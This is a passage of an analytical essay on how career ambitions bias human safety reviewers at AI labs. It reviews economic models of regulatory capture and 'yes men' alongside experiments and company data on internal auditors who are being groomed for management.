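The prospect of a role may influence a reviewer even if nobody has offered her one. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a series of regulators who may later join the firm they regulate. According to an earlier version of the paper, a firm that openly hires former regulators shows their successors that it rewards leniency. A safety tester could draw the same lesson if she saw a product manager hire her most lenient colleagues for the coding team. She would know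 to be lenient without discussing it with him, and an investigator would find no incriminating message.

### Telling a future manager what he expects

A reviewer may also go along with the team under review to look competent. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in a firm where nobody is corrupt and the employer wants the truth.

A manager wants to know some quantity, such as how dangerous a model is. He has a rough estimate and employs someone to produce a better one. He can't see how hard she works and will never learn the right answer, so he has to judge her by comparing her estimate with his. Paying her more when the two are close gives her a reason to work carefully, since careful estimates tend to agree. But she also has some idea of what he thinks, so she can maximise her pay by moving her report towards his opinion.

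Suppose a tester's experiments point to a severity of 7 and she has heard the manager guess 4. If he rewards agreement, she might report 5.5. He would then take her report as confirmation of his guess, although it is partly based on that guess. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop performance pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. The desire to conform also tends to centralise decisions, because subordinates' reports contain less independent information.

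Any employee whose boss evaluates her by judgement can have a reason to copy his opinions. An expected role can give her the same reason to copy someone who isn't her boss yet. A tester in an independent red team has no immediate reason to copy the opinions of the head of coding products, but if she wants to work for him, he is already assessing her, and her safety report is one of the few pieces of her work he will read. Model risk also fits Prendergast's assumption that nobody ever learns the right answer. If a lab adds safeguards after a severe rating and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the rating was too high.

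The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* raises a good objection to Prendergast's model. In that model, a manager who reveals his opinion early removes the employee's reason to investigate, so he should keep quiet until she reports. In practice, managers with yes-men around them tend to make their opinions obvious. The post suggests that they do this because they have bosses too. A manager whose staff disagree with him looks incompetent to the executive above him, so he prefers them to know what he thinks. If that is right, a product head may announce that his model is safe before the review starts, and the tester's agreement then helps both their careers.

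Nyman and Cummins studied a contest in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the firm rewards them by rank. This competition can worsen conformity by pushing employees to agree too much with what people already believed. Two testers who want the same product job are in a similar contest. The problem shrinks when the firm rewards each person under a separate contract.

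Economists disagree about whether better contracts could remove the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that within this kind of model an optimally designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports, contrary to Prendergast's claim that a firm must trade one against the other. Their result is less useful when a reviewer expects a later role, because the lab would have to write a contract that offsets a reward it doesn't control, from a manager who may not have offered anything yet.

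A reviewer's own dislike of lying may help keep her reports honest. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) added a cost of lying to a standard employment model, much like k in the small model. If the cost is high enough, the employer can offer the contract he would use if nothing were hidden. If only the employee knows how much she minds lying, some lying occurs. They also suggest that widespread incentive pay could make lying easier by conveying distrust, so a lab that used incentive pay to encourage honest reports might lose some of the honesty it already had.

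### When ambition makes a reviewer stricter

The hope of a later job can also improve the review. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, modelled a regulator who may later work for the firm she regulates. She can build skills that the firm would value, but the two may also collude. The government cares about how well she does her present job.

Che found two ways in which the revolving door between government and industry can help the government. The skills that make a regulator attractive to industry may also make her better at regulating. And if a firm can't observe her ability directly, she may regulate more aggressively to prove it. A tester who wants a job on the coding team has similar reasons to learn how software agents work and to find a flaw that the team's own engineers missed.

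Che also found that tolerating some collusion can increase enforcement. A regulator who hopes for a profitable side deal has to find something worth hiding first, so she monitors harder. Some of those deals then fall through, and the government learns of violations that a less diligent regulator would have missed.

The effect on the small model could be large. A tester with no plans to move might run the standard tests, believe the severity is 5 and report 5. An ambitious colleague might spend two more weeks on the same model, discover that the severity is 7 and report 6. Her report would be less honest than the first tester's but more accurate, and comparing it only with what she believes would miss this benefit.

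Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, explain why some employees conform and others defy. An employee may follow an instruction that contradicts his own evidence because the instruction also contains information. But if only he knows how good his evidence is, he may disobey to look able. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studied repeated dealings between regulators and managers of public utilities. When both sides serve short terms that end together, the firm has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the prospect of a later job can improve the firm's performance, because each side can respond to the other's past actions.

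Whether ambition makes a reviewer stricter or softer depends largely on what the hiring manager values. Some product managers want the tester who found the worst bug, particularly if she found it early enough to fix without delaying the launch, while others want someone who won't cause trouble. Che's more favourable result also depends on the manager judging the tester's skill by how strict she is, but he may learn just as much about her skill if she tells him about the flaw privately and leaves it out of the report. Theory can't settle which effect is larger, but researchers have tested this on internal auditors who expect to become managers.

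### Coming to believe the convenient conclusion

In all of these models, the reviewer knows what she thinks. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. On this account, the reviewer's estimate of the severity changes before she writes anything down, without her deciding to lower it.

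A tester who already imagines herself on the coding team may look at a failed safeguard from that team's side and think first of reasons an attack would be hard to repeat, which then come to mind more easily than reasons for alarm. If she has praised the product in a meeting, she may also adjust her opinion to fit what she said, to avoid thinking of herself as a hypocrite.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested such effects in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm each read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one case, a company pays $200 million for a football team that owes more than it owns and loses about $5 million a year. The company records $212 million of goodwill, an asset representing what a buyer pays beyond the value of identifiable property, and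 the auditor must accept or reject that entry.

Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Auditors in the company group approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group (p = 0.037). They also valued the companies somewhat more favourably, but the evidence is unclear because the paper reports p = 0.081, which is not statistically significant, while the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046.

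An effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the pressure was very weak. Nobody paid the auditors to favour a client or asked them to justify their answers to one. They also had good reasons to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The experiment can't show whether they believed their answers, because it recorded only one set of judgements.

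The second experiment separated public statements from private beliefs. The researchers recruited 112 paid participants, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave public advice about the company's value. They then wrote a private estimate for the experimenter and were told to be as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 if this estimate fell within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

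The agents' private estimates also differed by role, so they were not merely playing a part in public. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had biased them but had little idea by how much. When Moore and colleagues asked, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which together account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

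The third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a fixed $9, so none could profit from helping a client. The gap was smaller but still large, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Fifty-seven percent of the agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Getting to know the client for a few minutes made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients appeared less biased, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

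### How far the experiments apply to an expected role

One part of the second experiment resembles expecting a later role. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small payment plus the possibility of "future business" worth up to $10, which the client could grant after the negotiation. Neither the hope of future business nor a share of the gains made agents' private estimates significantly more biased.

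The hope of future business may have changed the agents' public behaviour. Only 17% of the agents with that hope endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. Most of their suggested changes pushed the client to demand an even better price, but 27% recommended moderation. These agents may have been trying to show that they were useful, which would make them more like Che's ambitious regulator than like yes-men. The numbers are small, though, and the overall comparison of the three groups is weaker than reported, because the paper's chi-squared value corresponds to a p of about 0.09, not below 0.05.

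Future rewards may still affect beliefs. The experiment had 56 agents across three payment schemes, fewer than twenty per scheme on average, and $10 is a much smaller reward than a career. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may distort beliefs less because people can tell themselves they acted as partisans for the pay. But a job on an admired team brings colleagues and a sense of belonging as well as a salary, and affiliation was what moved the private estimates.

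The experiments have other limits. Most participants in the second and third were amateurs playing invented roles, and none risked punishment for a false report. The agents always gave public advice before their private estimate, so some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. The experiments also had no neutral group, so we can't tell how far each side moved from what it would have believed without a client.

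The agents also had an explicit duty to take sides, which no safety reviewer has. A tester who hopes to join the coding team next year has a weaker tie to it than an agent has to a client sitting beside her. Her position is closer to the agent's once she has accepted the job, or when her manager expects her to help the product team succeed while also judging its model. The results make unconscious bias a serious possibility for reviewers in those situations, but they are suggestive at best for a reviewer with only a vague hope of moving.

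### Why disclosure and honesty are not enough

A lab could require reviewers to disclose the jobs they are considering, which would at least let managers assign sensitive reviews to someone else. If a reviewer who hopes to join the team she is reviewing does the review anyway, the executive who reads it has to guess how much to correct her ratings. She might rate the severity of a flaw as 6. The right figure might be 6 if she is scrupulous, 7 if she has understated the flaw, or 5.5 if she is about to inherit the team and has exaggerated. If the executive adds a point to every such report, he will delay safe products whenever the reviewer was accurate.

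An executive who knows that a reviewer hopes for a product or management role may still find the reviewer's figure hard to ignore. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a research summary, notes that biased advice keeps influencing people after they learn of the bias, because they start from the figure they heard and adjust too little. Disclosure can even make advisers feel freer to give slanted advice, since they have warned the listener. Cain, who wrote a dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, also found that the organisational setting can ease or worsen them. An executive who reads such reports every week may learn to correct for the bias better than a patient or a small investor could, but would still depend on reviewers to disclose hopes that they may not have admitted to themselves.

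Honesty helps only with deliberate slanting. Suppose the evidence supports a severity of 7, but the reviewer has talked herself into believing 6. Write b for this error, so b = 1. The report then falls short of the evidence by

b + p(f − h) / (2k)

A perfectly honest reviewer has a very large k, which brings the second part close to zero but doesn't change the first. She reports the 6 she believes, and the lab releases a model it should have held back.

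Heavier penalties for false reports have the same limit, because she doesn't think her report is false. Moore and colleagues add that punishment is distant and uncertain, while the relationship with a client is immediate. They conclude that ending partisan ties may be the only way to end the conflict. Short of that, a lab can have someone with no prospect of joining the team score the same test logs without seeing the first reviewer's rating. A second score of 7 would reveal the missing point whether the first reviewer had hidden it or failed to see it.

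## Experiments with internal auditors headed for management

In 2001, researchers raised the concern that an internal auditor may not resist pressure from a manager who could become her supervisor. Stewart and Yeo surveyed chief internal auditors in Singapore for *Two Factors Affecting Internal Audit Independence and Objectivity* (2001), which later studies cite as Goodwin and Yeo. They found that companies there commonly used internal audit as a management training ground, where future managers spend a few years before promotion.

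The survey showed that the practice was common, but not that it changed anyone's judgement. Stewart and Yeo asked chief auditors how their departments worked and did not compare the findings of auditors who expected a management job with those of auditors who didn't. They also found that audit departments had more contact with the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts and the auditors, when all the committee's members were independent directors. That contact might help an auditor resist a manager, but the survey couldn't test this.

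Many companies still use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. *Do Management Training Grounds Reduce Internal Auditor Objectivity and External Auditor Reliance?* (Suh, Masli and Sweeney, 2020) cites an estimate that 33% of companies worldwide and 64% of the Fortune 500 do so.

In four of five experiments since 2013, auditors bound for management were more lenient, or their peers expected them to be, under at least some conditions. The fifth found no difference. All five concern corporate auditors, and none involves an AI lab.

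### Siding with management over revenue

Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, ran the first experiment on the question, with 74 internal auditors. In the case they used, managers wanted an aggressive revenue recognition policy, which records income earlier or more generously than a cautious accountant would. For example, a software company might sign a three-year support contract for $3 million and record the whole amount in the first year, although it will do most of the work later.

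Rose and colleagues varied whether internal audit served as a training ground for senior managers and how much power the board had. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, describe this power as the board's control over auditors' promotion to senior management. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers' policy. Giving the board more power made auditors even less objective.

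The result on board power is surprising because companies usually strengthen boards to restrain managers. Perhaps the auditor sees a board that controls promotions as another party she has to please, and assumes that directors like high revenue too. Or she may rely on a strong board to catch whatever she lets through.

The experiment had only 74 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, a difference between the groups would be statistically significant only if it reached nearly half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between the middle auditor in a group of 100 and the one ranked 32nd. A smaller effect would usually go undetected, and a significant result in a sample this small probably overstates the effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the prospect of promotion makes auditors more lenient than it is of the size of that effect.

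### Koonce's objections

The same journal published a critique of the study, *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'* (Koonce, 2013). Koonce questioned whether the case captured how companies work, whether an experiment was the right method, whether Rose and colleagues should have predicted an interaction between their two factors, and whether they had relied on the right theory.

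Lack of realism weakens the result on boards more than it weakens the result on training grounds. Boards normally choose the chief executive, but they seldom decide which auditor will run a sales division. Auditors who had never worked under a board with that much say over promotions had to guess what it would want from them. They could imagine a training ground much more easily because so many companies use internal audit as one.

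Experiments can help isolate the effect of an expected promotion, which is hard to do with data from real companies. In those companies, managers choose whether to make internal audit a training ground for future managers, and ambitious people choose to work there. If these auditors write gentler reports, the cause could be the expected promotion, the kind of person who applies, or managers who already wanted weak audits. In an experiment, chance can decide which auditors read that they are headed for management. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the expected promotion.

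The drawback is that participants only imagine the prospect. Suh and colleagues point out that neither Rose and colleagues nor Hoos and colleagues identified their participants as people who worked in a training ground. A sentence about a future promotion is a much weaker incentive than a job an auditor has wanted for two years, so the experiments could understate the effect. They could also overstate it, because siding with management in an experiment has no consequences, while a real auditor has to put her name to a report that someone may check.

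Koonce's point about an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, also mainly concerns the board. A board's control over promotions should matter most to auditors who expect to be promoted, because an auditor who plans to stay in audit has little to gain from directors who hand out management jobs. If a powerful board made career auditors just as lenient, something other than the hope of promotion would have to explain the effect.

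Rose and colleagues attributed the auditors' leniency to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to reach. Eller (2014) explains in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* that Koonce objected that economic incentives could produce the same answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the auditors deliberately softened their judgements or made honest mistakes. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the prospect of promotion matters, but it leaves open which remedy would work.

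### Keeping quiet about a fraud

Eller's own experiment tested a more serious failure than agreeing to a generous accounting policy. He quotes a dilemma that Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, described in 2012. An auditor on a temporary assignment has just audited the business unit she most wants to join and has critical findings. Chambers asked whether she would report them or "sit on them".

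Eller emailed internal auditors and got responses from 157, or 5.5% of the valid addresses. He excluded one person who misremembered the size of the fraud. The rest averaged nearly 15 years of experience, and almost half were chief audit executives, who run an audit department. They read about Payton Landry, a senior internal auditor at a plastics manufacturer, who finds that the chief financial officer has apparently been recording expenses as assets for three years, which makes profits look higher. Nobody else has noticed, and company rules require Landry to tell the chief audit executive.

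Participants read one of four versions of the case. Landry was either staying in internal audit or about to move into senior management through a training programme, and the fraud raised net income by either 1% or 30%. Participants then estimated how likely Landry was to report the fraud.

| Effect of the fraud on net income | Landry stays in audit | Landry is about to join management |
|---|---|---|
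| Raises it by 1% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Raises it by 30% | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both sizes together | 90.0% | 77.8% |

The prospect of a management job lowered the estimate by about 12 percentage points (p < 0.001), so the expected chance that Landry would keep quiet more than doubled, from 10% to 22%. The difference is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and Eller's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18 points. The size of the fraud made no significant difference. The drop looks bigger for the large fraud, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

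These figures measure what auditors expect of a colleague. When Eller asked how likely they would be to report the fraud themselves, the averages were 98.0% without the prospect of a management job and 98.6% with it. Eller suspects that people were trying to look good. Every group's average was also above 97%, which left almost no room for the prospect to make a difference. The answers about themselves therefore don't show whether the prospect affects auditors' own conduct.

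The estimates about Landry are still some evidence, because the participants were experienced and 78% said auditors at their organisation had moved into management, so they may have been drawing on what they had seen. But they may also have been applying the common belief that ambitious people protect their careers, which would produce the same estimates even if real auditors in Landry's position almost always reported.

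Eller also tried to settle Koonce's theoretical question. Participants rated Landry's responsibility to report on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages ranged only from 6.91 to 6.97 across the four versions. Eller concluded that auditors know their duty even when they are less willing to carry it out, which favours deliberate calculation over motivated reasoning.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the participants were judging someone else's duty and had no promotion at stake, so motivated reasoning would distort Landry's view but not theirs. If Landry were calculating, he should also have more to lose when a promotion is close. Yet for the large fraud, participants rated his likelihood of facing personal costs at 3.34 out of 7 if he was bound for management and 3.08 if he was staying in audit, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.57).

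Participants also thought Landry would feel less urgency if he expected a management job (p = 0.011). They thought he would feel more urgency about a large fraud than a small one only if he was staying in audit, although the evidence for this pattern is weaker (p = 0.081). Delay may matter more in a lab than in this case, because a safety finding that is a week late may arrive after the launch.

### Reporting to management or to the board

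Hoos and colleagues asked 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry to advise on a major investment as a consulting task. Management favoured the investment and the audit committee opposed it. The auditors rated the business risks and made an overall recommendation. The researchers varied whether the audit department was a training ground for management and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the audit committee.

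Hoos and colleagues found that the effect of the reporting line on risk ratings depended on the type of department. To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose auditors in an ordinary department rate the investment's risk at 6 out of 10 whether they report to management or to the committee. Auditors in a training ground would also give a 6 when reporting to the committee, but a 4 when reporting to management, which is closer to what management wants to hear.

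If that were the only result, a lab could expect a reviewer who hopes to join the product team to give more honest risk ratings when she sends them to the board instead of to the executives who want the launch.

The recommendations make this less convincing. Auditors in a training ground gave more favourable recommendations, as management wanted. But auditors also gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected. Reporting to the committee made auditors in a training ground franker about the risks but did not make their final advice more cautious.

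One possible reason is that management already wanted the investment, while an auditor who favoured it had to argue for it before a reluctant committee. Another is that auditors felt freer to recommend the investment after listing its risks frankly. In a lab, a reviewer might report a weak safeguard frankly to the board and still advise a launch. The directors would gain little from having her report to them if they read only her recommendation and not the test results, which would let them disagree with her.

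The interaction also needs confirmation from a larger study. Dividing 79 auditors among four versions of a case leaves about 20 in each, and a difference between two groups of that size has to reach about 0.6 of a standard deviation to be significant. Eller cites a 2013 draft with 88 auditors, nine more than in the published version. The draft also found lower risk ratings for management and more favourable recommendations for training grounds, so these two results, at least, did not depend on which auditors the final analysis included.

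In the doctoral dissertation *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) tested a similar combination and found no effect. Experienced internal auditors in the United States and India assessed the risk of fraud and the risk that a company's controls would fail. The experiment compared career auditors with auditors in a management training ground, and auditors who reported to the chair of the audit committee with those who reported to the chief financial officer.

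Chacko expected career auditors to make more conservative judgements, particularly if they reported to the committee chair. But their judgements did not differ significantly from those of auditors headed for management, regardless of reporting line, and adding control variables did not change this result.

Chacko describes the two groups' judgements as comparable, but a non-significant difference is strong evidence against an effect only if the measurement was precise enough to detect one. The task may also explain the result. Rose and colleagues and Hoos and colleagues both gave auditors a management view to support. An auditor assessing fraud and control risks may be less sure which answer, if any, her future boss would prefer.

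These three experiments show why it matters what a board is given, but they don't show that a board reliably protects a reviewer's judgement. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, objectivity fell when the board gained control over the auditor's reward. In the experiment by Hoos and colleagues, sending the auditor's report to the audit committee helped with the risk ratings but not with the recommendation. A lab that says its safety staff "answer to the board" could mean either arrangement, and the results for the first were worse.

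### Auditors who really worked in a training ground

Suh and colleagues recruited internal auditors in Mexico according to where they actually worked, so the auditors did not have to imagine a promotion. Some worked in departments that served as training grounds for management, and others did not. Some worked for family-controlled companies, in which the family owned 62% on average. The auditors spent 20 to 25 minutes on a case and said how strongly they would propose one of two solutions. The researchers scored their answers from −3 to +3, with higher scores for more conservative choices.

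Internal auditors gave less objective answers when their department was a training ground for management (p = 0.008), but this depended on whether a family controlled the company (p = 0.030). Objectivity was lower in the training grounds of non-family firms, while the opportunity for promotion made no difference in family firms.

Suh and colleagues compared two theories about family firms. In the first, a controlling family uses its power for its own benefit, so an auditor who wants promotion has even more reason to be lenient. In the second, the family's interests align with the long-term health of the company, so the family wants to hear about problems. The results favoured the second theory. They also fit Che's argument that ambition can make a reviewer stricter.

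This study's participants actually worked in training grounds but, unlike those in the earlier experiments, were not randomly assigned. People who want to become managers may already see things from management's side when they join the department, and companies with training grounds may differ in other ways. The researchers controlled for some personal characteristics, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

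The effect was also too small to show clearly in which solution the auditors chose. Overall, 70% chose the more conservative one. This share varied across the four kinds of workplace, but a simple test of the variation just missed significance (p = 0.056). The evidence is stronger for an effect on how firmly auditors leaned towards a solution than on which one they chose.

In a second study, Suh and colleagues gave 76 external auditors from Big Four accounting firms a description of a company and asked how much they would rely on its internal audit department. The external auditors relied less on departments that served as training grounds (p = 0.011). The researchers report that this effect appeared only in non-family firms and that doubts about the internal auditors' objectivity fully explained it.

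The claim that family control removes the effect has weaker support here than in the first study. The standard test of whether the effect differed between family and non-family firms was far from significant (p = 0.371). The researchers also compared training grounds in non-family firms with the other three combinations as a group, and that difference was significant (p = 0.047), but it could partly reflect outsiders' distrust of training grounds in general. The study is good evidence of that general distrust, which would matter to a lab that wants outsiders to trust its internal reviews, but it didn't test whether the distrust is deserved.

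The external auditors also chose a solution to the case themselves, and their answers were more conservative than the internal auditors', averaging 1.83 compared with 1.12 (p = 0.021). People with no career in the company may be stricter. But the two groups also had different training and jobs, so the gap can't be attributed to career prospects alone.

### Direction and size

The studies differ most in how close their participants came to holding a real expectation of promotion.

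| Study | Who had the prospect of a management job | What participants judged | Result for those with the prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | Participants, in an experimental case | Management's revenue policy | More likely to side with management |
| Eller | A fictional colleague | Whether he would report a fraud | Less likely to report, by about 12 points |
| Hoos and colleagues | Participants, in an experimental case | A major investment | More favourable recommendations; risk ratings closer to management's view when reporting to management |
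| Chacko | Participants, in an experimental case | Fraud and control risks | No significant difference |
| Suh and colleagues, first study | Participants, in their real workplaces | Two solutions to a case | Less objective, but only in non-family firms |

None of these studies found that the prospect of a management job made auditors stricter overall. That counts against the more hopeful theory that ambitious reviewers generally prove themselves by being tough. It doesn't refute the theory, because participants judged a fixed set of facts and couldn't investigate further, and investigation is where ambition would be most likely to help.

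For the same reason, the studies can't show whether a reviewer who expects a later product or management role would run fewer tests. Landry had already found the fraud, and the auditors in the other cases were given the facts at the start. The experiments are therefore much more relevant to ratings, wording and escalation than to the scope of tests.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Eller's 12 points is the most concrete estimate, but it is a prediction about a fictional man. The experiments by Rose and colleagues and Hoos and colleagues were small enough that they could exaggerate any effect that exists. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results than null ones, so other experiments like Chacko's may have gone unpublished. The results fit a moderate effect in some settings better than a large effect in all of them.

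The future boss's preferences may account for much of that variation. The effect appeared when managers clearly preferred a particular revenue policy or investment, and it disappeared in family firms, whose owners may have preferred caution. A safety reviewer who hopes to work for a product head usually knows that he wants to launch, so her situation is more like that of the auditors who gave way. It is more like that of the family-firm auditors if she has seen him promote a tester who delayed his last product for a good reason.

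## Company data on the costs and benefits of rotating auditors

The experiments measure only the auditor's answer. In a real company, a supervisor may send a lenient report back, the audit committee may ask questions about it, and external auditors check the accounts again. Company data can show whether any harm remains after those checks. They can also show benefits that an experiment with fixed facts would miss. For example, an auditor whom managers respect may get more problems fixed. All of this research concerns corporate internal audit, and none of it comes from an AI lab.

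### Worse accounts where auditors rotate

Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, asked whether companies that rotate internal auditors into management publish worse accounts. They interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairmen about how rotation affects financial reporting, then tested the resulting ideas on archival data. Companies that rotated their auditors had lower financial reporting quality than companies that didn't. The difference was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

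Financial reporting quality is how faithfully a company's accounts show its real condition. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually infer it from signs such as accounts that a company later has to correct. It matters more than an auditor's answer to a hypothetical case, because investors lose money when accounts are wrong. But it also depends on the company's accountants, who prepare the accounts, and the outside firm that checks them, so a difference between companies could have causes other than lenient internal auditors.

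The interviews had also suggested several compensating controls, arrangements that make up for a weakness elsewhere. Christ and colleagues found that some controls could reduce the harm. They included consistent leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management.

Suppose an auditor on a two-year assignment finds that a warehouse counts its stock carelessly. She hopes for a job in the division that runs the warehouse, so she calls the problem minor. A chief auditor who has led the department for ten years may remember that the warehouse failed its last two counts, and send the report back. If the audit committee regularly asks about that division, the chief has another reason to look closely.

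It is less obvious why direction from management would help, since managers are the people an ambitious auditor wants to please. Perhaps the managers giving direction were senior enough to want accurate figures from every division. Or perhaps rotating auditors mainly lacked experience and needed someone to tell them where to look, in which case career incentives would explain less of the damage.

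Companies choose both their controls and whether to rotate auditors, so the evidence on each has the same weakness. A company with an attentive audit committee probably also has careful accountants, and its accounts might have been good whatever the committee decided about rotation.

### What external auditors charge

External auditors can save time by using internal auditors' work instead of repeating it, if they trust it. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function*, found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a management training ground. Repeated work could explain the difference. If an outside firm plans 9,000 hours of its own work and relies on internal auditors for another 1,000, redoing half of those 1,000 hours would raise its bill by nearly 6%.

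Messier and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out why the fees were higher. External auditors thought that internal auditors in departments used as management training grounds were less objective than others but no less competent. Hiring more talented reviewers would therefore not help a lab reassure outsiders who doubt its reviewers' objectivity but not their competence.

The higher fees show distrust but don't prove it is deserved. Auditing standards require external auditors to assess both the objectivity and the competence of an internal audit department, and some may simply treat a promotion scheme as a warning sign. But audit firms compete for clients, so if the distrust were plainly unfounded, a firm could win business by ignoring it and charging less.

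Suh and colleagues found similar distrust in their later experiment. A lab whose reviewers often move into product jobs may therefore have to let regulators and outside evaluators do more of their own testing.

### Which companies choose rotation

Over half of companies with an internal audit department use it to prepare people for management, according to Messier and colleagues, though estimates vary. Some hire auditors for this purpose, while others move existing employees into internal audit briefly before promoting them. The practice seems most common among large companies. Caterpillar, General Electric, Honeywell and IBM have routinely put finance executives in charge of internal audit for a few years.

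This pattern can make rotation look harmful when it isn't. Suppose there are 100 complex companies, of which 20% publish a serious error in their accounts, and 100 simple ones, of which 5% do. Eighty of the complex companies rotate their auditors, but only 20 of the simple ones do. Even if rotation had no effect, 17 of the 100 companies that rotate would publish an error, compared with 8 of the 100 that don't. Rotation can also appear to raise audit fees, because complex companies cost more to audit whoever works in their internal audit department.

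Researchers can deal with much of this by comparing companies of similar size and complexity, but a company's motives for rotating auditors are harder to measure. Joe Steakley, who ran internal audit at the hospital operator HCA, suggested that some companies may rotate finance executives through the top audit job because "they don't want a strong internal-audit function". The managers of such a company might also tolerate aggressive accounting, and then ending the rotation would not fix its poor accounts.

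Selection can also hide harm. *The Impact of using Internal Audit as Management Training Ground*, a 2017 conference paper, used a worldwide survey that the Institute of Internal Auditors ran in 2015. It found that auditors in training grounds tended to work for larger organisations and had better training opportunities. Those advantages should improve their work, in which case a simple comparison of companies would understate the harm from rotation.

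Most of the randomised experiments found an effect in the same direction, and selection can't explain their results. This makes it more plausible that rotation causes at least part of the difference in accounts.

### Leaving before they learn the job

Rotation gives auditors a future boss to please, and it removes them soon after they have learned the work. If a department's auditors all stay for three years and a third are replaced each year, then at any time a third of them have less than a year's experience, and the average is a year and a half. If they stayed for twelve years, the average would be six. The department with three-year stays would probably miss more problems, even if none of its auditors expected a promotion.

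Richard Chambers of the Institute of Internal Auditors raised this concern about chief auditors in particular. He asked what long-term perspective on risk someone could give an audit committee after only 36 months in the post, and recommended an assignment of at least five years. But Greg Grocholski, who ran internal audit at Dow Chemical for three years, said that auditors who stay too long can become complacent.

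The evidence is mixed on whether weaker objectivity or weaker competence is the bigger problem. The external auditors studied by Messier and colleagues doubted the objectivity of internal auditors in training grounds, but not their competence. The 2017 conference paper found that auditors in training grounds were less objective and less competent, judging by their individual characteristics. The controls that Christ and colleagues identified don't settle the question, because an experienced supervisor can correct a beginner's mistake as well as an ambitious auditor's omission.

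Short tenure can't explain the experimental results, because auditors with similar experience gave different answers depending on whether they expected to move into management. It may explain part of the difference in company accounts. A cleaner test would compare departments whose auditors move into management at the same company after three years with departments whose auditors leave for other employers after three years. If both groups did equally poor work, the cause would be inexperience, but if only the first group did, career incentives would be the better explanation.

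A lab needs to know whether its reviews suffer from reviewers' career incentives or from their inexperience, because the remedies differ. None of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness held the post for a full year. A reviewer who leaves that quickly may not have learned where a model's weaknesses usually lie, even if she has no interest in a product job. Longer terms would help with inexperience. A cooling-off period would leave that problem in place, and could worsen it if it discouraged experienced engineers from joining the review team.

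The conference paper also reports that, contrary to its prediction, training-ground auditors were significantly more likely to comply with the profession's standards. Training and the structures of a large organisation may explain this, and may partly make up for weaker individual skills. But the paper found nothing that offset the auditors' lower objectivity.

That is compatible with the finding that compensating controls reduce the harm from rotation, because the two studies measured different things. A strong supervisor or audit committee can protect the accounts by catching what a biased auditor leaves out, without making the auditor any less biased. At a lab, controls would therefore work only as long as someone with enough time and knowledge kept checking the reviewer's work.

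### Recommendations that managers use

In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 chief audit executives. The executives thought that senior managers were more likely to use auditors' recommendations when the audit department served as a training ground for future managers.

Chief audit executives are not neutral on this question, and they were reporting their beliefs about other people. Carcello and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, one with 147 executives averaging about 25 years' experience and one with 47 people averaging about 13, recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk. The results agreed with the survey. The main reason was that managers thought training-ground auditors had more natural ability.

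The managers may well be right about ability, since companies often fill these jobs with people they already think could run a division. But ability may not be enough. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) found in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* that internal audit monitors financial reporting effectively only when it is both competent and independent.

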